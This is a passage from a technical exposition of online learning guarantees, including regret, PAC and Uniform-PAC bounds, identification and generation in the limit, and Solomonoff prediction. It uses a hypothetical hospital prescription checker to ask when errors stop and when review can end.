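This is close to a mistake count, with the threshold defining what counts as a mistake. But the gap is based on the policy's expected result, so if a patient dies under the best possible policy, the gap is zero and the count does not change.

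Suppose two systems each use the best policy in all but a few episodes. System A has one gap of 10, and system B has a thousand gaps of 0.01.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 10 | 10 |
| Episodes with a gap above 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Episodes with a gap above 0.005 | 1 | 1,000 |

System A gave one patient the worst possible treatment, while system B gave a thousand patients a treatment slightly below the best. The two systems have the same regret but different numbers of large errors. Dann and colleagues use the similar example of rare severe complications and frequent minor side effects.

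The regret is the area under the graph of N<sub>ε</sub> against ε, so the counts at all thresholds together also determine the regret. For system A the graph has height 1 from 0 to 10, and for system B it has height 1,000 from 0 to 0.01, so both systems have a regret of 10.

A bound on regret does not guarantee even a finite number of large errors. Part (c) of Dann and colleagues' Theorem 2 states that for any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly, some algorithm satisfies the bound in some environment and still makes infinitely many errors there. In their construction, the algorithm uses the best policy until the bound has grown enough to allow one bad episode, runs the bad policy for that episode, and then repeats the cycle. If the bound is √T and the bad policy has a gap of 10, the bad episodes are numbers 100, 400, 900 and so on. The first million episodes include a hundred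 bad ones, and more continue to occur indefinitely, although the wait between them has by then grown to nearly 20,000 episodes.

### Theorem 1 and its exception

The usual guarantee on N<sub>ε</sub> is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". The designer picks a threshold ε and a failure probability δ, and the theorem guarantees that N<sub>ε</sub> stays below some number F with probability at least 1 − δ. This limits the number of errors larger than ε but not the total loss from smaller ones. If ε is 0.1, a learner with a gap of 0.09 in every episode has a count of zero and satisfies the guarantee, but its regret after a million episodes is 90,000. Many PAC algorithms behave roughly like this because they stop learning once they have found a policy that is good enough.

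Dann and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound on the number of errors larger than ε, for a small enough ε, and an expected regret that grows more slowly than T across all problems with two actions and yes-or-no rewards.

The proof compares two worlds. In both, drug 1 works for 55% of patients. Drug 2 works for 50% in the first world and 60% in the second. Suppose a learner in the first world has a 95% chance of prescribing drug 2, the worse drug there, at most 20 times in total. Any sequence of results from those trials is at least 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.012, times as likely in the second world as in the first. So the learner in the second world has a probability of at least about 1.1% of also abandoning drug 2 after at most 20 trials, even though drug 2 is the better drug there. It then loses an average of 0.05 per patient forever, so its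 expected regret grows in proportion to the number of patients. To avoid this, a learner must keep trying the drug that looks worse, which is an error each time in the first world.

Sukenik and Merlis (2026), in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits*, observe that the theorem's proof assumes a deterministic learner, and they prove that a randomized learner can have both guarantees. Their example is Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution for the success rate of each drug, draws one value from each, and prescribes the drug with the highest value. Its expected regret grows slowly, and its expected N<sub>ε</sub> is finite for every ε. They also prove that no deterministic learner can achieve a finite expected count on every such problem.

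The exception provides limited reassurance because N<sub>ε</sub> is calculated from a randomized policy's average performance. Suppose a learner gives the worse drug to one patient in a hundred, and that drug is five percentage points less effective. The policy's gap is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. With a threshold of 0.001, none of these rounds count as errors, though some patients still receive the worse drug. Dann and colleagues' argument about the number of actual trials also applies to randomized learners, so any learner with slowly growing expected regret on all these problems must prescribe the worse drug infinitely often.

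### Uniform-PAC

Dann and colleagues' own solution is a stronger guarantee called Uniform-PAC. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, N<sub>ε</sub> stays below a function F(ε) for all ε > 0 simultaneously, where F grows at most polynomially in 1/ε. If F(ε) is 100/ε², for example, at most one episode ever has a gap above 10, at most 100 have a gap above 1, and at most 10,000 have a gap above 0.1.

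Their Theorem 3 has three consequences for functions of the form C<sub>1</sub>/ε + C<sub>2</sub>/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's gaps converge to zero. The learner also has a PAC bound at every threshold. Its regret is at most of order √(C<sub>2</sub>T) plus a constant, again up to logarithmic factors.

The bound on regret follows from the area under the graph. With F(ε) = 100/ε² and a million episodes, in the worst case the learner makes as many large errors as F allows. Gaps of up to 0.01 contribute at most 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 to the regret. The area under F from 0.01 to 10 adds 9,990, so the regret is at most 19,990. This is consistent with Theorem 1 because the limit holds only with probability 1 − δ. Otherwise, regret can grow in proportion to T, and so can its expected value.

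Existing algorithms did not meet the new standard. Many are optimistic, meaning that they keep a confidence interval for the value of each action and choose the action whose interval has the highest upper end. In several algorithms with good regret bounds, the width of the interval is proportional to √((ln T)/n), where n is the number of times the learner has tried the action. While an action goes untried, n stays the same but ln T grows, so the interval widens until the learner tries the action again, and this happens infinitely often. UBEV, the algorithm that Dann and colleagues propose, uses intervals that shrink roughly like √((ln ln n)/n). These do not widen with time, so the learner can permanently stop trying a bad action.

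The resulting bounds on the number of errors are finite but very large. For a problem with 50 states, three actions and ten steps, UBEV's bound on the number of episodes with a gap above 0.1 is about 7.5 billion, before constant and logarithmic factors. Dann and colleagues also give a lower bound for any algorithm, which for these values is on the order of 15 million. They simulated problems of this size for only 10 million episodes. To include three older algorithms in the comparison, they had to shorten the waiting periods required by the theory by factors of a thousand to a million. Otherwise these algorithms would never have changed their policy in 10 million episodes, even with five states.

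Later work extends Uniform-PAC to problems with too many states to list. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) describes each situation by d numerical features and obtains a count of order d³H⁵/ε². *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023) covers a broader range of models. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026), which covers environments that respond to actions without randomness, obtains d²H⁶/ε². With ten features (d), ten steps (H) and a threshold (ε) of 0.1, the first and third formulas both give 10 billion.

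*Frozen Policy Iteration* also allows the linear model to be slightly wrong. If the model's error is at most κ, the theorem counts only gaps larger than the sum of ε and a term proportional to √d H² κ log(H/κ). With ten features, ten steps and an error of 0.001, this term is about 2.9 times an unspecified constant, while the largest possible gap is 10. Gaps below this threshold could occur in every episode, so the guarantee depends heavily on having a nearly correct model.

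Each of these guarantees can fail with probability up to δ. Sukenik and Merlis stress that when this happens, the learner may perform badly forever. If δ is 5%, a hundred hospitals that each train their own learner could expect up to five such failures. Lowering δ increases the bounds only logarithmically, but δ cannot be zero. For Thompson sampling, by contrast, Sukenik and Merlis prove that the gap converges to zero with probability 1.

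Uniform-PAC also does not limit when the errors occur. F(ε) = 100/ε² allows one episode with a gap above 10, which may come after a million good ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, consider this unacceptable in clinical trials, where later patients should benefit from what doctors learned from earlier ones. Under their guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in every round t stays below a function that decreases as t grows. If that function is 10/√t, no gap after round 10,000 exceeds 0.1.

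Liu and colleagues prove that this guarantee implies Uniform-PAC and that the reverse does not hold. The best possible rate of decrease is about 1/√t. With only a few treatments to compare, a learner can achieve this rate by permanently discarding each treatment once the evidence against it is strong enough. Optimistic learners do not achieve it, because they may return to a bad treatment late in the trial.

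## The time of the last mistake

A mistake bound limits how many errors a learner makes but not when it makes them, so a hospital that reviews every order its checker handles can't tell from the bound alone when it can stop reviewing. Convergence guarantees concern the time of the last mistake, the round after which the learner never errs again.

The oldest of them comes from an attempt to formalize how children acquire language. In E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), a language is a set of sentences. The learner sees sentences from an unknown language one at a time, and after each one it guesses which language in a given collection they come from. It identifies the language in the limit if all its guesses are right from some point on. According to *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025), Gold showed this to be impossible for essentially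 any interesting collection that contains an infinite language.

Let language L<sub>k</sub> contain the numbers from 1 to k, and let L<sub>∞</sub> contain every positive whole number. A teacher repeats the number 1 until the learner guesses L<sub>1</sub>, which it must eventually do to learn that language. The teacher then adds 2 and repeats both numbers until the learner guesses L<sub>2</sub>, then adds 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so the true language is L<sub>∞</sub>, but the learner guesses a wrong language infinitely often.

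### Eventually, by a deadline, or with an announcement

Identification in the limit requires only that the learner's errors eventually stop. Gold also defined two stronger standards. In fixed-time identification, the learner must be right by a round set in advance. In finite identification, the learner must at some point announce that its guess is correct. The same three-way distinction applies to the errors of any learner.

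A mistake bound implies that errors stop eventually, since a finite number of mistakes must include a last one. It doesn't imply a deadline. For the hypothetical prescription checker, no deadline in days or orders is possible, because an informative order can come arbitrarily late. (Uniform-PAC has a similar gap, since the learner's errors shrink to zero at no stated time.)

A deadline for the last mistake can be set by counting only distinct orders, but it can be very late. The ten warning signs can occur in 1,024 combinations. Suppose the right rule contains the first nine signs, and the hospital first sends the 1,022 combinations that include at least one of those nine, then the order with no signs. The checker still has no information about the tenth sign, so it can make its last mistake on the 1,024th and final combination, the order that shows only the tenth sign.

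The checker can often determine much earlier that it will make no more mistakes. It can do so as soon as all the remaining rules agree on every possible order. For example, if the ten single-sign orders come first, their verdicts leave only one rule, so the checker can determine this after ten orders.

Provided that one of the rules is right, the hospital could justifiably end supervision after a trial period if the deadline had passed or if the checker had made a justified announcement. Knowing only that errors will stop eventually would not justify this, however long the trial. A mistake bound on its own would justify it only if the checker had already made all the mistakes the bound allows. Oddly, this means that the hospital could end supervision if the checker made ten mistakes during the trial, but might not be able to if it made none.

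### A game without feedback

Kleinberg and Mullainathan revived Gold's model in 2024 with an easier task, inspired by language models. The learner, now called a generator, has to produce new sentences from the target language but doesn't have to name the language. In the version that Kleinberg and colleagues study, the generator outputs a sentence that the adversary has not yet shown, and the adversary then shows a new sentence from the target language. An output outside the target language is a mistake, but nobody tells the generator whether its output was valid. A comparable hospital system would draft new orders after seeing only orders that pharmacists had approved, and would get no feedback on its drafts.

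Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every countable collection of infinite languages, some generator eventually stops making mistakes. Whether an operator can use the deadline for the last mistake depends on what determines it. *GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026), a library of computer-checked proofs about this game, states the three versions of the guarantee. In generation in the limit, the deadline can depend on both the target language and the order in which its sentences arrive. In non-uniform generation it can depend only on the language, and in uniform generation it is the same for every language in the collection. An operator who doesn't know the target language can use only a uniform deadline. Even this deadline is a number of distinct sentences, so a long trial with many repeated sentences may not reach it.

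In Kleinberg and colleagues' example of two overlapping languages, the adversary first shows the n sentences they share, say a million. A careful generator also uses only shared sentences, so its one mistake comes in round n + 1, when no shared sentences are left. The adversary's reply then reveals the target language.

From the start, a careless generator could output sentences found only in the first language. If the second language is the target, this generator makes 1,000,001 mistakes, the last of them in the same round as the careful generator's only mistake. Both generators therefore satisfy the same guarantees about the time of the last mistake.

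### Doubling weights

A generator can't observe its mistakes, but it can work out which languages would make its last output a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm, adapted from work by Joshi and colleagues on learning from correct demonstrations, uses this information. For a finite class of N languages, it works as follows.

1. Give every language a weight of 1.
2. For each unseen sentence, add up the weights of the languages that contain it, and output the sentence with the highest total.
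3. When the adversary shows its sentence, set the weight of every language that lacks this sentence to zero.
4. Double the weight of every remaining language that lacks the generator's own output.

The doubling steers the generator toward languages under which it would already have made many mistakes. The proof of the mistake bound relies on the total weight never rising. Step 4 adds at most the weight of the languages that lack the generator's sentence, and step 3 removes the weight of those that lack the adversary's sentence. The generator chose the sentence whose containing languages have the most total weight, so the weight added can't exceed the weight removed.

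The target language's weight never decreases, and it doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes it is 2<sup>M</sup>, which can't exceed the total weight of N, so M ≤ log<sub>2</sub> N. In the example with two languages, the weights start at 1 and 1. After the mistake in round n + 1 they are 0 and 2, and the weight of 2 can't double again.

With 1,024 languages, the generator makes at most ten mistakes. The halving algorithm has the same limit, but it needs to be told whether its answers are correct. Kleinberg and colleagues also use a construction based on Littlestone's trees to show that for every N, some class of N languages forces log<sub>2</sub> N mistakes, rounded down.

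Their Theorem 5.1 adds a deadline. The closure dimension of a class is the size of the largest finite set of sentences that some group of its languages has in common. In the example with two languages it is n. The theorem states that for any finite class, the algorithm makes at most log<sub>2</sub> N mistakes and makes the last one no later than a round equal to the closure dimension, which is the earliest deadline any generator can guarantee. (The example gives n + 1 instead of n only because the generator moves first in each round. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the order of play can shift these numbers by one.)

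A generator meets the deadline if it outputs an unseen sentence common to all the languages that still fit, whenever such a sentence exists. The algorithm does this automatically, because such a sentence receives all the remaining weight. So with finitely many languages, an operator can have both few mistakes and an early deadline.

In principle, the generator can also detect when it will make no more mistakes. Once the languages that still fit have infinitely many sentences in common, it can never run out of safe outputs, because ruling out more languages can only enlarge the common set. The common set is infinite by the time the generator has seen more sentences than the closure dimension.

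The number of mistakes is also bounded when some examples are false. A variant of the algorithm lowers the weight of contradicted languages instead of deleting them, and it makes at most 2(k + log<sub>2</sub> N) mistakes if the adversary shows k sentences from outside the target language. With 1,024 languages and five false examples, the limit is 30 mistakes. It is an open question whether a generator can have both this mistake bound and a good deadline.

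The lack of feedback matters more in larger classes. In *No-Regret Language Generation*, Li, Raman and Tewari (2026) found the exact optimal mistake bound for any class, a question Kleinberg and colleagues had left open. They also proved that a finite Littlestone dimension d, which limits a predictor to d mistakes in total, doesn't guarantee any such limit for a generator. In some classes, a generator's mistakes over T rounds must grow in proportion to d log(1 + T/d).

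The algorithm can also be too slow to run. Jimenez, Kozachinskiy and Opazo (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, examine rules much like those of the prescription checker. Suppose a generator sees examples of dangerous orders and has to invent new ones, perhaps to test another system. If the rule reacts only to signs that are present, a fast generator exists, and its number of mistakes is at most proportional to the number of signs. If the rule can also react to the absence of a sign, no fast generator can keep its mistakes reasonably low, even for rules with three conditions, assuming that one-way functions exist, as is standard in cryptography. There are few enough three-condition rules to store a weight for each, but finding the best unseen order may require searching through exponentially many orders.

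### How late the deadline can be

Even for very small classes, the deadline can be too late to be useful. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) calculates deadlines for languages defined by finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of states that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. For three infinite languages over a two-letter alphabet, each defined by an automaton with at most ten states, the mistake bound is one, but the general formula gives a deadline of 2<sup>1000</sup> distinct strings, a number with 302 digits.

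For a simpler kind of automaton, whose only cycles are loops from a state to itself, the formula gives a deadline of about 268 million strings. Butoi and Cotterell also prove an exponential lower bound for this type, so the long wait doesn't just reflect a loose proof. A hundred false examples add only 300 strings to the deadline. If the generator can ask once whether a particular string belongs to the target language, the deadline can fall to about 524,000 strings.

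For context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets, a deadline exists but no general method can compute it. Butoi and Cotterell explain a construction by Arenas and colleagues that turns any computer program into a pair of grammars. If the program halts after t steps, the two grammars' languages share exactly 2<sup>t</sup> strings. A method for calculating the deadline would therefore also determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved no method can do. The generator still makes at most one mistake on each pair.

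### When there are infinitely many languages

With infinitely many candidates, equal weights would add up to infinity. Kleinberg and colleagues instead put the languages in a list and give the i-th one a starting weight of 1/i². These weights add up to π²/6, or about 1.64. The algorithm considers only the first 2<sup>t</sup> languages in round t, so it can make up to log<sub>2</sub> i mistakes before it takes the i-th language into account. After that, the doubling argument allows at most log<sub>2</sub>(i²π²/6) more. Theorem 6.1 adds the two together:

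mistakes on the i-th language ≤ 3 log<sub>2</sub> i + log<sub>2</sub>(π²/6).

For the millionth language, the limit is 60 mistakes.

This algorithm may converge slowly. The best deadlines known come from a method by Charikar and Pabbaraju that favors languages early in the list. In each round, it goes through the list and, for each language that still fits, keeps only the options in that language, unless that would leave none. Let m(L<sub>i</sub>) be the size of the largest finite set of sentences that the i-th language shares with some group of earlier ones. In Kleinberg and colleagues' version, the last mistake on that language comes no later than round i − 1 or round m(L<sub>i</sub>) + 1, whichever is later. The number of mistakes is at most 2(i − 1), which is nearly two million for the millionth language.

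Theorem 6.4 shows that, for some lists of languages, any generator whose deadlines are within a constant factor of the best known ones must make at least i − 1 mistakes on the i-th language. The proof arranges sentences in infinitely long rows. Language L<sub>i</sub> contains all of row i, plus the first 10 sentences of row 1, the first 100 of row 2, the first 1,000 of row 3 and so on, up to row i − 1.

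The adversary shows the first 10 sentences of row 1, which belong to every language. The generator now has to commit itself. If it outputs another sentence from row 1, it is right only if the target is L<sub>1</sub>. If it moves on to the start of row 2, it is right for every language except L<sub>1</sub>. Whatever it does, the adversary has a good reply:

- If the generator moves on, the adversary makes L<sub>1</sub> the target. The generator has erred in round 11, although the best known deadline for L<sub>1</sub> is round 1.
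- If the generator stays, the adversary continues with row 2, and the output was a mistake for every later language.

The same dilemma arises after 110 sentences, after 1,110, and at the end of each later stretch. A generator that always stays meets its deadlines but has made i − 1 mistakes by the time it reaches L<sub>i</sub>. A generator that moves on at the end of row k can miss the deadline for L<sub>k</sub> by a factor of about ten. Replacing 10 with a larger number in the construction increases this factor, so no constant bounds it.

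Li and Zhang worked out every optimal compromise for languages built this way. The table gives two of them, for the rows described above. The deadline is the number of distinct sentences the generator must see before all its later outputs are certain to be valid.

| Target | Always stay: mistakes | Always stay: deadline | Always move on: mistakes | Always move on: deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
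| L<sub>2</sub> | 1 | 11 | 1 | 111 |
| L<sub>4</sub> | 3 | 1,111 | 1 | 11,111 |
| L<sub>7</sub> | 6 | 1,111,111 | 1 | 11,111,111 |

A generator can also stay at some boundaries and move on at others. Li and Zhang prove that no deterministic generator can improve on the best of these mixtures for one language without doing worse in some other way. The exact trade-off for other classes is still unknown.

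### When to stop checking

Suppose the target is L<sub>7</sub>, each mistake costs $1,000, and reviewing an output costs $1. An operator who pays only for mistakes would prefer the generator that always moves on, because its mistakes cost at most $1,000 instead of $6,000. An operator who has to review every output until the deadline would prefer the one that always stays, because the review costs about $1.1 million instead of $11.1 million, and the $5,000 difference in mistake costs is negligible by comparison.

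The comparison assumes that the operator knows the target language. Usually the operator doesn't, and with infinitely many candidates the deadlines have no upper limit. The mistake bound for L<sub>i</sub> has no upper limit either, but it grows so slowly with i that a rough guess of i is good enough. If the target might be anywhere among the first million languages, an operator who only needs to limit the number of mistakes can plan for up to 60, but one who wants to stop checking has to wait for the latest of a million deadlines.

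Trial results can't replace a guarantee that mistakes will stop by a known time. Li and colleagues describe a class in which the possible outputs come in blocks of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each language excludes at most one output from each block. A generator that knows the trial will last 1,000 rounds can take all its outputs from one large block, so it makes at most one mistake. In permanent use it has to keep moving to new blocks, and no generator can guarantee that its mistakes ever stop. In another of their classes, each language excludes some finite set of outputs. Mistakes always stop eventually, but for a trial of any length, there is a language for which every output in the trial is a mistake.

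Ending the review can also invalidate the mistake bound. When the prescription checker is down to two rules that disagree about one combination of drugs, it is guaranteed to make at most one more mistake only if a verdict on that mistake eliminates the wrong rule. Without a verdict, the checker can make the same mistake every time a doctor orders the combination. The generator, by contrast, learns from new examples and not from reviews of its output, so its operator can stop checking without affecting the bound, as long as valid examples keep arriving.

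Every deadline or announcement also depends on the assumption that the right hypothesis is in the class. Suppose two drugs are harmless alone but dangerous together. After ten single-sign orders, the checker has dropped both drugs from its rule, is left with one candidate, and announces that it will make no more mistakes. It then lets through the first order that combines them. If a pharmacist is still reviewing orders, the verdict eliminates the last candidate and shows that none of the 1,024 rules was right. If the hospital ended the review at the announcement, the checker will also let through every later order that combines the two drugs.

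## How a complexity-weighted prior sets the error budget

The checker lets the dangerous pair of drugs through because no rule in its class reacts to pairs of signs. The hospital could add rules that do. Ten signs form 45 pairs, so there are 2<sup>55</sup> rules that each react to some set of signs and pairs. This raises the halving algorithm's limit from ten mistakes to 55, even if pairs turn out not to matter.

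With unequal prior weights, this protection raises the mistake limit by much less if pairs don't matter. A hypothesis's prior weight is the share of belief the learner gives it before seeing any data. Suppose the hospital gives half of the total weight to the 1,024 old rules and half to the larger class, divided equally within each. An old rule then has a weight of at least 1/2,048, and any other rule has a weight of 2<sup>−56</sup>. A weighted version of the halving algorithm makes at most 11 mistakes if an old rule is right, which is one more than the limit without the protection, and at most 56 if the right rule involves pairs.

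### Weighted halving

The weighted algorithm gives every hypothesis a prior weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. It then works like ordinary halving, except that it chooses the answer whose supporting hypotheses have the most total weight, instead of the answer that most hypotheses give.

Whenever the algorithm errs, the hypotheses that shared its answer held at least half of the surviving weight, and the algorithm deletes them. After M mistakes, at most 2<sup>−M</sup> of the weight survives. The right hypothesis still has its original weight w, so w ≤ 2<sup>−M</sup>, and therefore

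M ≤ log<sub>2</sub>(1/w).

Doubling a hypothesis's weight lowers its limit by one mistake. But the weights can't add up to more than 1, so lowering the limit for some hypotheses raises it for others, and at most 2<sup>b</sup> hypotheses can have a limit of b or less.

A hospital that trusts its current rule can favor it heavily and add only a few mistakes to the limit for the other rules, as long as it leaves them some weight. If it gives the current rule 90% of the weight, the checker never errs when that rule is right, because the rule always has a majority. The other 1,023 rules share the remaining 10%, and their limit rises from ten mistakes to 13. At 99%, it rises to 16. At 100%, the other rules have no weight, so if one of them is right, the checker can make any number of mistakes.

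Unequal weights also work for infinite classes. If the cut-off for a dangerous dose can be any positive whole number y, the hospital can give it the weight 1/(y(y + 1)), and these weights add up to 1. The checker then makes at most 19 mistakes if the cut-off is 1,000 and at most 39 if it is a million. Kleinberg and colleagues give the ith language in their list a weight of 1/i² for the same purpose.

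As with ordinary halving, the hospital can update these limits after every verdict. If the surviving hypotheses have total weight W and the right one has weight w, there can be at most log<sub>2</sub>(W/w) more mistakes.

### Weights from program length

The hospital could even include every rule that a computer can calculate. A natural way to weight so large a class is by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed universal machine (one that can run any program, given a suitable translation). A hypothesis of complexity K gets the weight 2<sup>−K</sup>, so if it is true, the learner makes at most K mistakes.

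These weights add up to at most 1 because the programs are self-delimiting, meaning no valid program is the beginning of another. If you toss a coin for each bit of a program, the probability of getting a particular program of L bits is 2<sup>−L</sup>. No two programs can result from the same series of tosses, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

This class makes the realizability assumption much easier to meet, because the right rule only has to be computable. It no longer has to be one of 1,024 candidates or involve only signs and pairs. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, consider computability a very weak assumption. In exchange, the hospital no longer has a single error limit for the whole class. At most 2<sup>20</sup> hypotheses, about a million, have a complexity of 20 bits or less, and the infinitely many others have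 higher limits.

### Solomonoff prediction

Ray Solomonoff proposed this kind of weighting in 1964, as part of a general theory of how to predict a sequence of bits from its beginning. His predictor relies on the universal mixture,

M(x) = Σ<sub>p</sub> 2<sup>−length(p)</sup>,

where the sum covers the programs p whose output starts with the string x. (It leaves out programs that are just longer copies of others, with unused bits at the end.) M(x) is the probability that a universal machine prints x first when its input consists of coin tosses. Short programs dominate the sum, since each extra bit halves a program's contribution. After seeing x, the predictor gives the next bit b the probability M(xb)/M(x). No program can compute M exactly, so a real system can only approximate it.

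Suppose the true sequence is deterministic and its shortest program has K bits. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, give a short derivation of the bound on total deviation. Let p<sub>t</sub> be the probability that the predictor gives to the true bit in round t, so that 1 − p<sub>t</sub> is its deviation from a perfect prediction. Since 1 − p is never more than ln(1/p),

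Σ (1 − p<sub>t</sub>) ≤ Σ ln(1/p<sub>t</sub>) = ln(1/(p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>p<sub>3</sub>…)) ≤ K ln 2.

The last step holds because the product of all the p<sub>t</sub> is the weight that M assigns to the whole sequence, and the shortest program alone contributes 2<sup>−K</sup> to that weight.

K ln 2 is about 0.69K, so for a sequence with a 1,000-bit program the total deviation is at most 693. The expected number of mistakes has the same limit if the predictor guesses each bit at random with the probabilities that M gives. If it always guesses the more probable bit, the limit is 1,000 mistakes. A wrong guess then means that the true bit had a probability of at most 1/2, so the product p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>p<sub>3</sub>… falls by at least half, which uses up at least one of the K bits. Chernov and colleagues regard a limit of order K as the best one can expect for binary sequences,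 because each round reveals only one bit about the environment.

The bound limits the total number of errors but not when they occur. Rathmanner and Hutter examine the simplest case, a predictor that has seen n ones in a row. The probability it gives to a zero next is about 2<sup>−K(n)</sup>, up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. This probability doesn't fall steadily as n grows. It is higher after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a program that switches to zeros after a million rounds is shorter than one that switches after 982,093. Both probabilities are tiny, and the sum of the probabilities over all n is finite. But a hypothesis that goes wrong at a round number always has more weight than one that goes wrong at a random-looking number of similar size.

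The prescription checker has to predict only the verdicts, not the orders. One could apply Solomonoff prediction to one long string of orders and verdicts, but the bound would then depend on the complexity of both. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, illustrate this with a program that tells black-and-white films from color ones. The distinction is simple, but realistically describing which films will arrive is complex.

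They prove that the total deviation on the verdicts can in fact grow without limit, although very slowly, for some sequences of orders, even if the right verdict is always "safe". The sum of the squared deviations stays finite. For a rule with a k-bit program that runs within a fixed time limit, it is at most of order k³(log k)⁴. A checker that always gives the more probable verdict therefore still makes finitely many mistakes, but the proven limit is far above k. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that the total deviation stays bounded if the predictor takes the orders as given and predicts only the verdicts. Weighted halving already works this way, because its hypotheses are rules for verdicts and don't predict which orders will come.

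### Environments with randomness

If the sequence contains noise, no predictor can avoid errors altogether. Hutter (1999), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, therefore compares the universal predictor with an informed one, which knows the true probabilities and always guesses the more probable bit. Let μ be the computable probability distribution that generates the sequence, and let E be the informed predictor's expected number of errors in the first n rounds. Hutter's Theorem 2 states that the universal predictor, if it also guesses the bit it considers more probable, makes fewer than

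H + √(4EH + H²)

additional errors on average. H measures how far its probabilities are from the true ones over the n rounds, and is less than K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant.

Suppose μ has a complexity of 1,000 bits, so that H is about 693 without the constant, and that noise makes the informed predictor wrong in 1% of rounds. In a million rounds, the informed predictor makes 10,000 errors and the universal predictor makes at most about 6,000 more. In 100 million rounds, the informed predictor makes 1,000,000 errors and the universal predictor makes at most about 53,000 more. The bound on the excess falls from 60% of the unavoidable errors to 5%, but it keeps growing in absolute terms, so it limits regret without setting a fixed error budget. A fixed budget exists only if the informed predictor's expected errors are finite over an unlimited time. When E is zero, the formula gives 2H, or about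 1.39K, which is weaker than the limit of K for deterministic sequences.

The number of errors also depends on how the predictor turns probabilities into guesses. Hutter describes a game with two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with four white and two black. A dealer picks the die for each throw by a fixed rule. The player pays $3 per round and receives $5 for guessing the color correctly, so the player makes money only by being wrong in fewer than 40% of rounds. A player who knows the rule and always guesses the likelier color is wrong in a third of rounds, while one who knows the rule but guesses at random, in proportion to the true probabilities, is wrong in four-ninths and loses money. The universal predictor isn't given the rule, but if it always guesses the color to which it assigns the higher probability, its expected profit becomes positive after about 229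 rounds for each bit of μ's complexity.

### Errors still to come

Once a system has been running for some time, its operator cares about the errors that remain, and these may be far fewer than the total bound allows. Chernov and colleagues give the example of a sequence that repeats one random-looking color image of 512 by 512 pixels. The image takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so the total bound allows millions of errors. But after a few repetitions, any reasonable predictor will predict the same image again.

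Their first theorem makes this precise. After the predictor has seen a string x of ℓ symbols, the expected total of its future squared deviations from the true probabilities is at most

(K(μ|x) + K(ℓ)) ln 2,

plus a constant. K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ with x as input. In the example, one copy of the image is enough to describe all the rest, so the bound falls from millions to a constant after the first round.

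The term K(ℓ) accounts for errors caused by late changes in the sequence. Suppose the environment produces ℓ zeros and then ones forever. Just before the change, the rest of the sequence is trivial to describe given that the change comes now, so K(μ|x) is small. But the zeros so far don't reveal when the change will come, and the predictor gives it a probability of only about 2<sup>−K(ℓ)</sup>. For most values of ℓ around a million, K(ℓ) is at least about 20 bits.

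A second theorem replaces K(ℓ) with a term that depends on how atypical the data are for the true environment. It also uses a form of conditional complexity that never increases as data accumulate. For typical data, the resulting bound doesn't grow with the length of the record.

The operator can't calculate either theorem's bound, because both depend on the true environment, which is unknown. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that if the future is very different from the past, the conditional bound is almost as high as the original one. But a hospital with a finite list of weighted rules can calculate the remaining limit for each rule.

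### The choice of machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the universal machine, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. If a c-bit translation program lets machine U run every program written for machine V, complexities on U are at most c bits higher than on V. A translation program of 1,000 bits, or only 125 bytes, can therefore add 1,000 errors to the bound.

The wanted rule may have a one-bit program on one universal machine, while on another every program for it may need a million-bit preamble. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) cites a 2015 paper by Leike and Hutter for the result that a sufficiently poor choice of machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large. Choosing a machine therefore sets the prior weights, and choosing the one with the one-bit program has the same effect as a hospital giving half the weight to its favorite rule.

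Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the choice matters only for short sequences, because enough data will outweigh any machine's initial bias. They suggest giving the predictor all relevant scientific knowledge before it starts, so that every sequence it has to continue is already long. Their reply gives a good reason to expect that the predictor will eventually be right, but it is less helpful for an error budget, which also counts the errors made before the data outweigh the bias. If background knowledge removes most of these errors, the low budget depends on the quality of that knowledge.

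A designer can also spread the weight over many machines and use data to shift it toward the suitable ones. Young studies a predictor of this kind, which learns from a set of training sequences. Its average excess error falls to zero as the training set grows. But Young also proves that every such predictor is equivalent to ordinary Solomonoff prediction on some machine. The designer still has to choose the machines' initial weights, and a machine with a low initial weight takes longer to dominate the predictions.

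### Following the single most probable hypothesis

The limit of log<sub>2</sub>(1/w) holds only if the learner combines the votes of all its hypotheses. Many practical methods select one hypothesis instead. The minimum description length principle, which Rathmanner and Hutter present as an approximation to Solomonoff prediction, selects the hypothesis that allows the shortest encoding of the data. When hypotheses make definite predictions, this means following the simplest one that has not yet erred.

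Such a learner can make far more mistakes because, as Chernov and colleagues note, each mistake may eliminate only one hypothesis. Every hypothesis it follows before reaching the right one has at least the right one's weight, w. Since the weights add up to at most 1, the number of mistakes is at most 1/w − 1. For a hypothesis with a complexity of 20 bits, the limit is 1,048,575 mistakes instead of 20.

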